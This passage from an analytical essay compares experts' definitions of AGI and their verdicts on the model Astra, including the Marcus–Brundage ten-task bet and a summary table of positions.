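Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right. Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra was inconsistent on some of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam, though the exam didn't test whether an eight-year-old would do better.

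Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd argument against human-level AI, because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher and few people could match him at everything he does. The creative spark is a better candidate for a missing ability. AI systems have since helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, which looks creative to many people. But a person guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and a model stronger than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof. AI therefore seems to have at least some creativity in mathematics, but it is far less clear that Astra has it or that it extends beyond mathematics.

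Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power for simple queries. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less and still learn and reason better. Nobody has built such a system, and Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest. But once trained, Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did. Bach can reply that the resources used in training count too. His standard is also well above human level, so a machine could match any person at learning and still fail it.

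Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, argues in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that AGI could one day deliver the revolution that LLMs probably never will. He and his co-authors say LLMs lack persistent goals, reliable reasoning over long tasks, and independence from the people who formulate their tasks and correct their mistakes.

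Reasoning over long tasks has improved considerably since they wrote, judging by Claude Fable 5.2's results on freelance projects. Independence has improved less, since no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks. Persistent goals haven't clearly appeared. Agents can pursue a goal for hours, but a person normally gives it to them, and many developers would consider it a safety problem if a model chose its own long-term goals.

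### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If the judges agree that it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000/22,000).

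The tasks fall into three rough groups:

- **Understanding and learning:** follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, and master the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Reliable professional work:** write biographies without inventing facts, write legal briefs without inventing cases, produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.
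- **Exceptional achievement:** write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

The first two groups contain seven tasks, so eight successes require at least one from the third. Hardly any human could meet that standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he also helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop their definition. The first complaint is fair, because Marcus and Brundage say they took some criteria from a test of intelligence on a par with leading humans. The second is weaker, because the bet came before both that definition and Astra, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test after seeing the result.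 He does, however, use two standards that could give different verdicts.

According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. Some now look close to being solved. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, although those games are small and have no time pressure. Its formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task. But the bet requires success on almost any game and arbitrary proofs, so a few impressive cases aren't enough.

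The bet, like OpenAI's charter, refers to "systems" in the plural, so Brundage could win with eight specialised programs, none of them general. A single system that succeeded at eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, as Marcus accepts. Failure would be much weaker evidence against AGI, because a machine could match most people at nearly everything and still never win an Oscar.

### Facts, standards and words

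People with opposite views on AGI could agree on how to check Walsh's prediction and the claim that models can't tell when they are likely to be wrong, because both are about facts. The same goes for whether agents can complete months of work without help. Results on such questions quickly go out of date, so two people may also disagree because one has tried a newer model.

Even if Bach and Chen agreed exactly on how much text a model was trained on and what it could do afterwards, they could still judge it by different standards. Bach could count the amount of text against it, because a more efficient learner would cope better where data are scarce. Chen could regard the amount as irrelevant, because someone who needs a contract checked has little reason to care how long the checker took to learn law.

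Some apparent opponents hardly disagree. Agüera y Arcas's definition of AGI requires only an open-ended range of tasks, so he can accept everything Goertzel says about Astra's lack of creativity. If both stopped using the term, they might find little left to argue about. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer to whether machines have it is yes in one sense and no in another. It adds that "AGI" makes people think of science-fiction robots even when they explicitly mean something more modest. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that there is no stable definition or measure by which to judge Astra.

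The table compares the main positions. Few of these people have said what would change their minds. An asterisk marks answers inferred from the standards they use.

| Who | Definition or standard | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | None given at the launch; OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work | Probably arrived with Astra | Evidence that Astra can't do most such work* |
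| Huang | None given | Arrived with Astra | Unclear without a definition |
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, at almost any level | Arrived with the first LLMs | Evidence that models can do only what developers trained them to do* |
| Chen and colleagues | Enough breadth and depth, compared with individual people | Arrived by February 2026 | Widespread failure at ordinary tasks outside the tests* |
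| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not established | Efficient learning of many skills unlike its games* |
| Goertzel | Human-level generality with real creativity | Not yet | Original work beyond a faster version of his own* |
| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people from much less data | Not yet | A compact system that does this* |
| Marcus | Robust, flexible competence in new situations | Not yet | Success at eight of the ten tasks, as strong evidence |
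| Walsh | All human cognitive abilities | Doubtful | A long, unsuccessful search for easy tasks that the system fails* |
| Vannacci | Intelligence that a known mechanism doesn't explain | Not established | Behaviour that token prediction can't fully account for |
| Rebecca Johnson | No existing definition is stable enough | No basis for a claim of AGI | An agreed definition and a valid way to measure it* |
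| *Turing cycles* | Human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities | Yes in one sense, no in another | A more specific question* |
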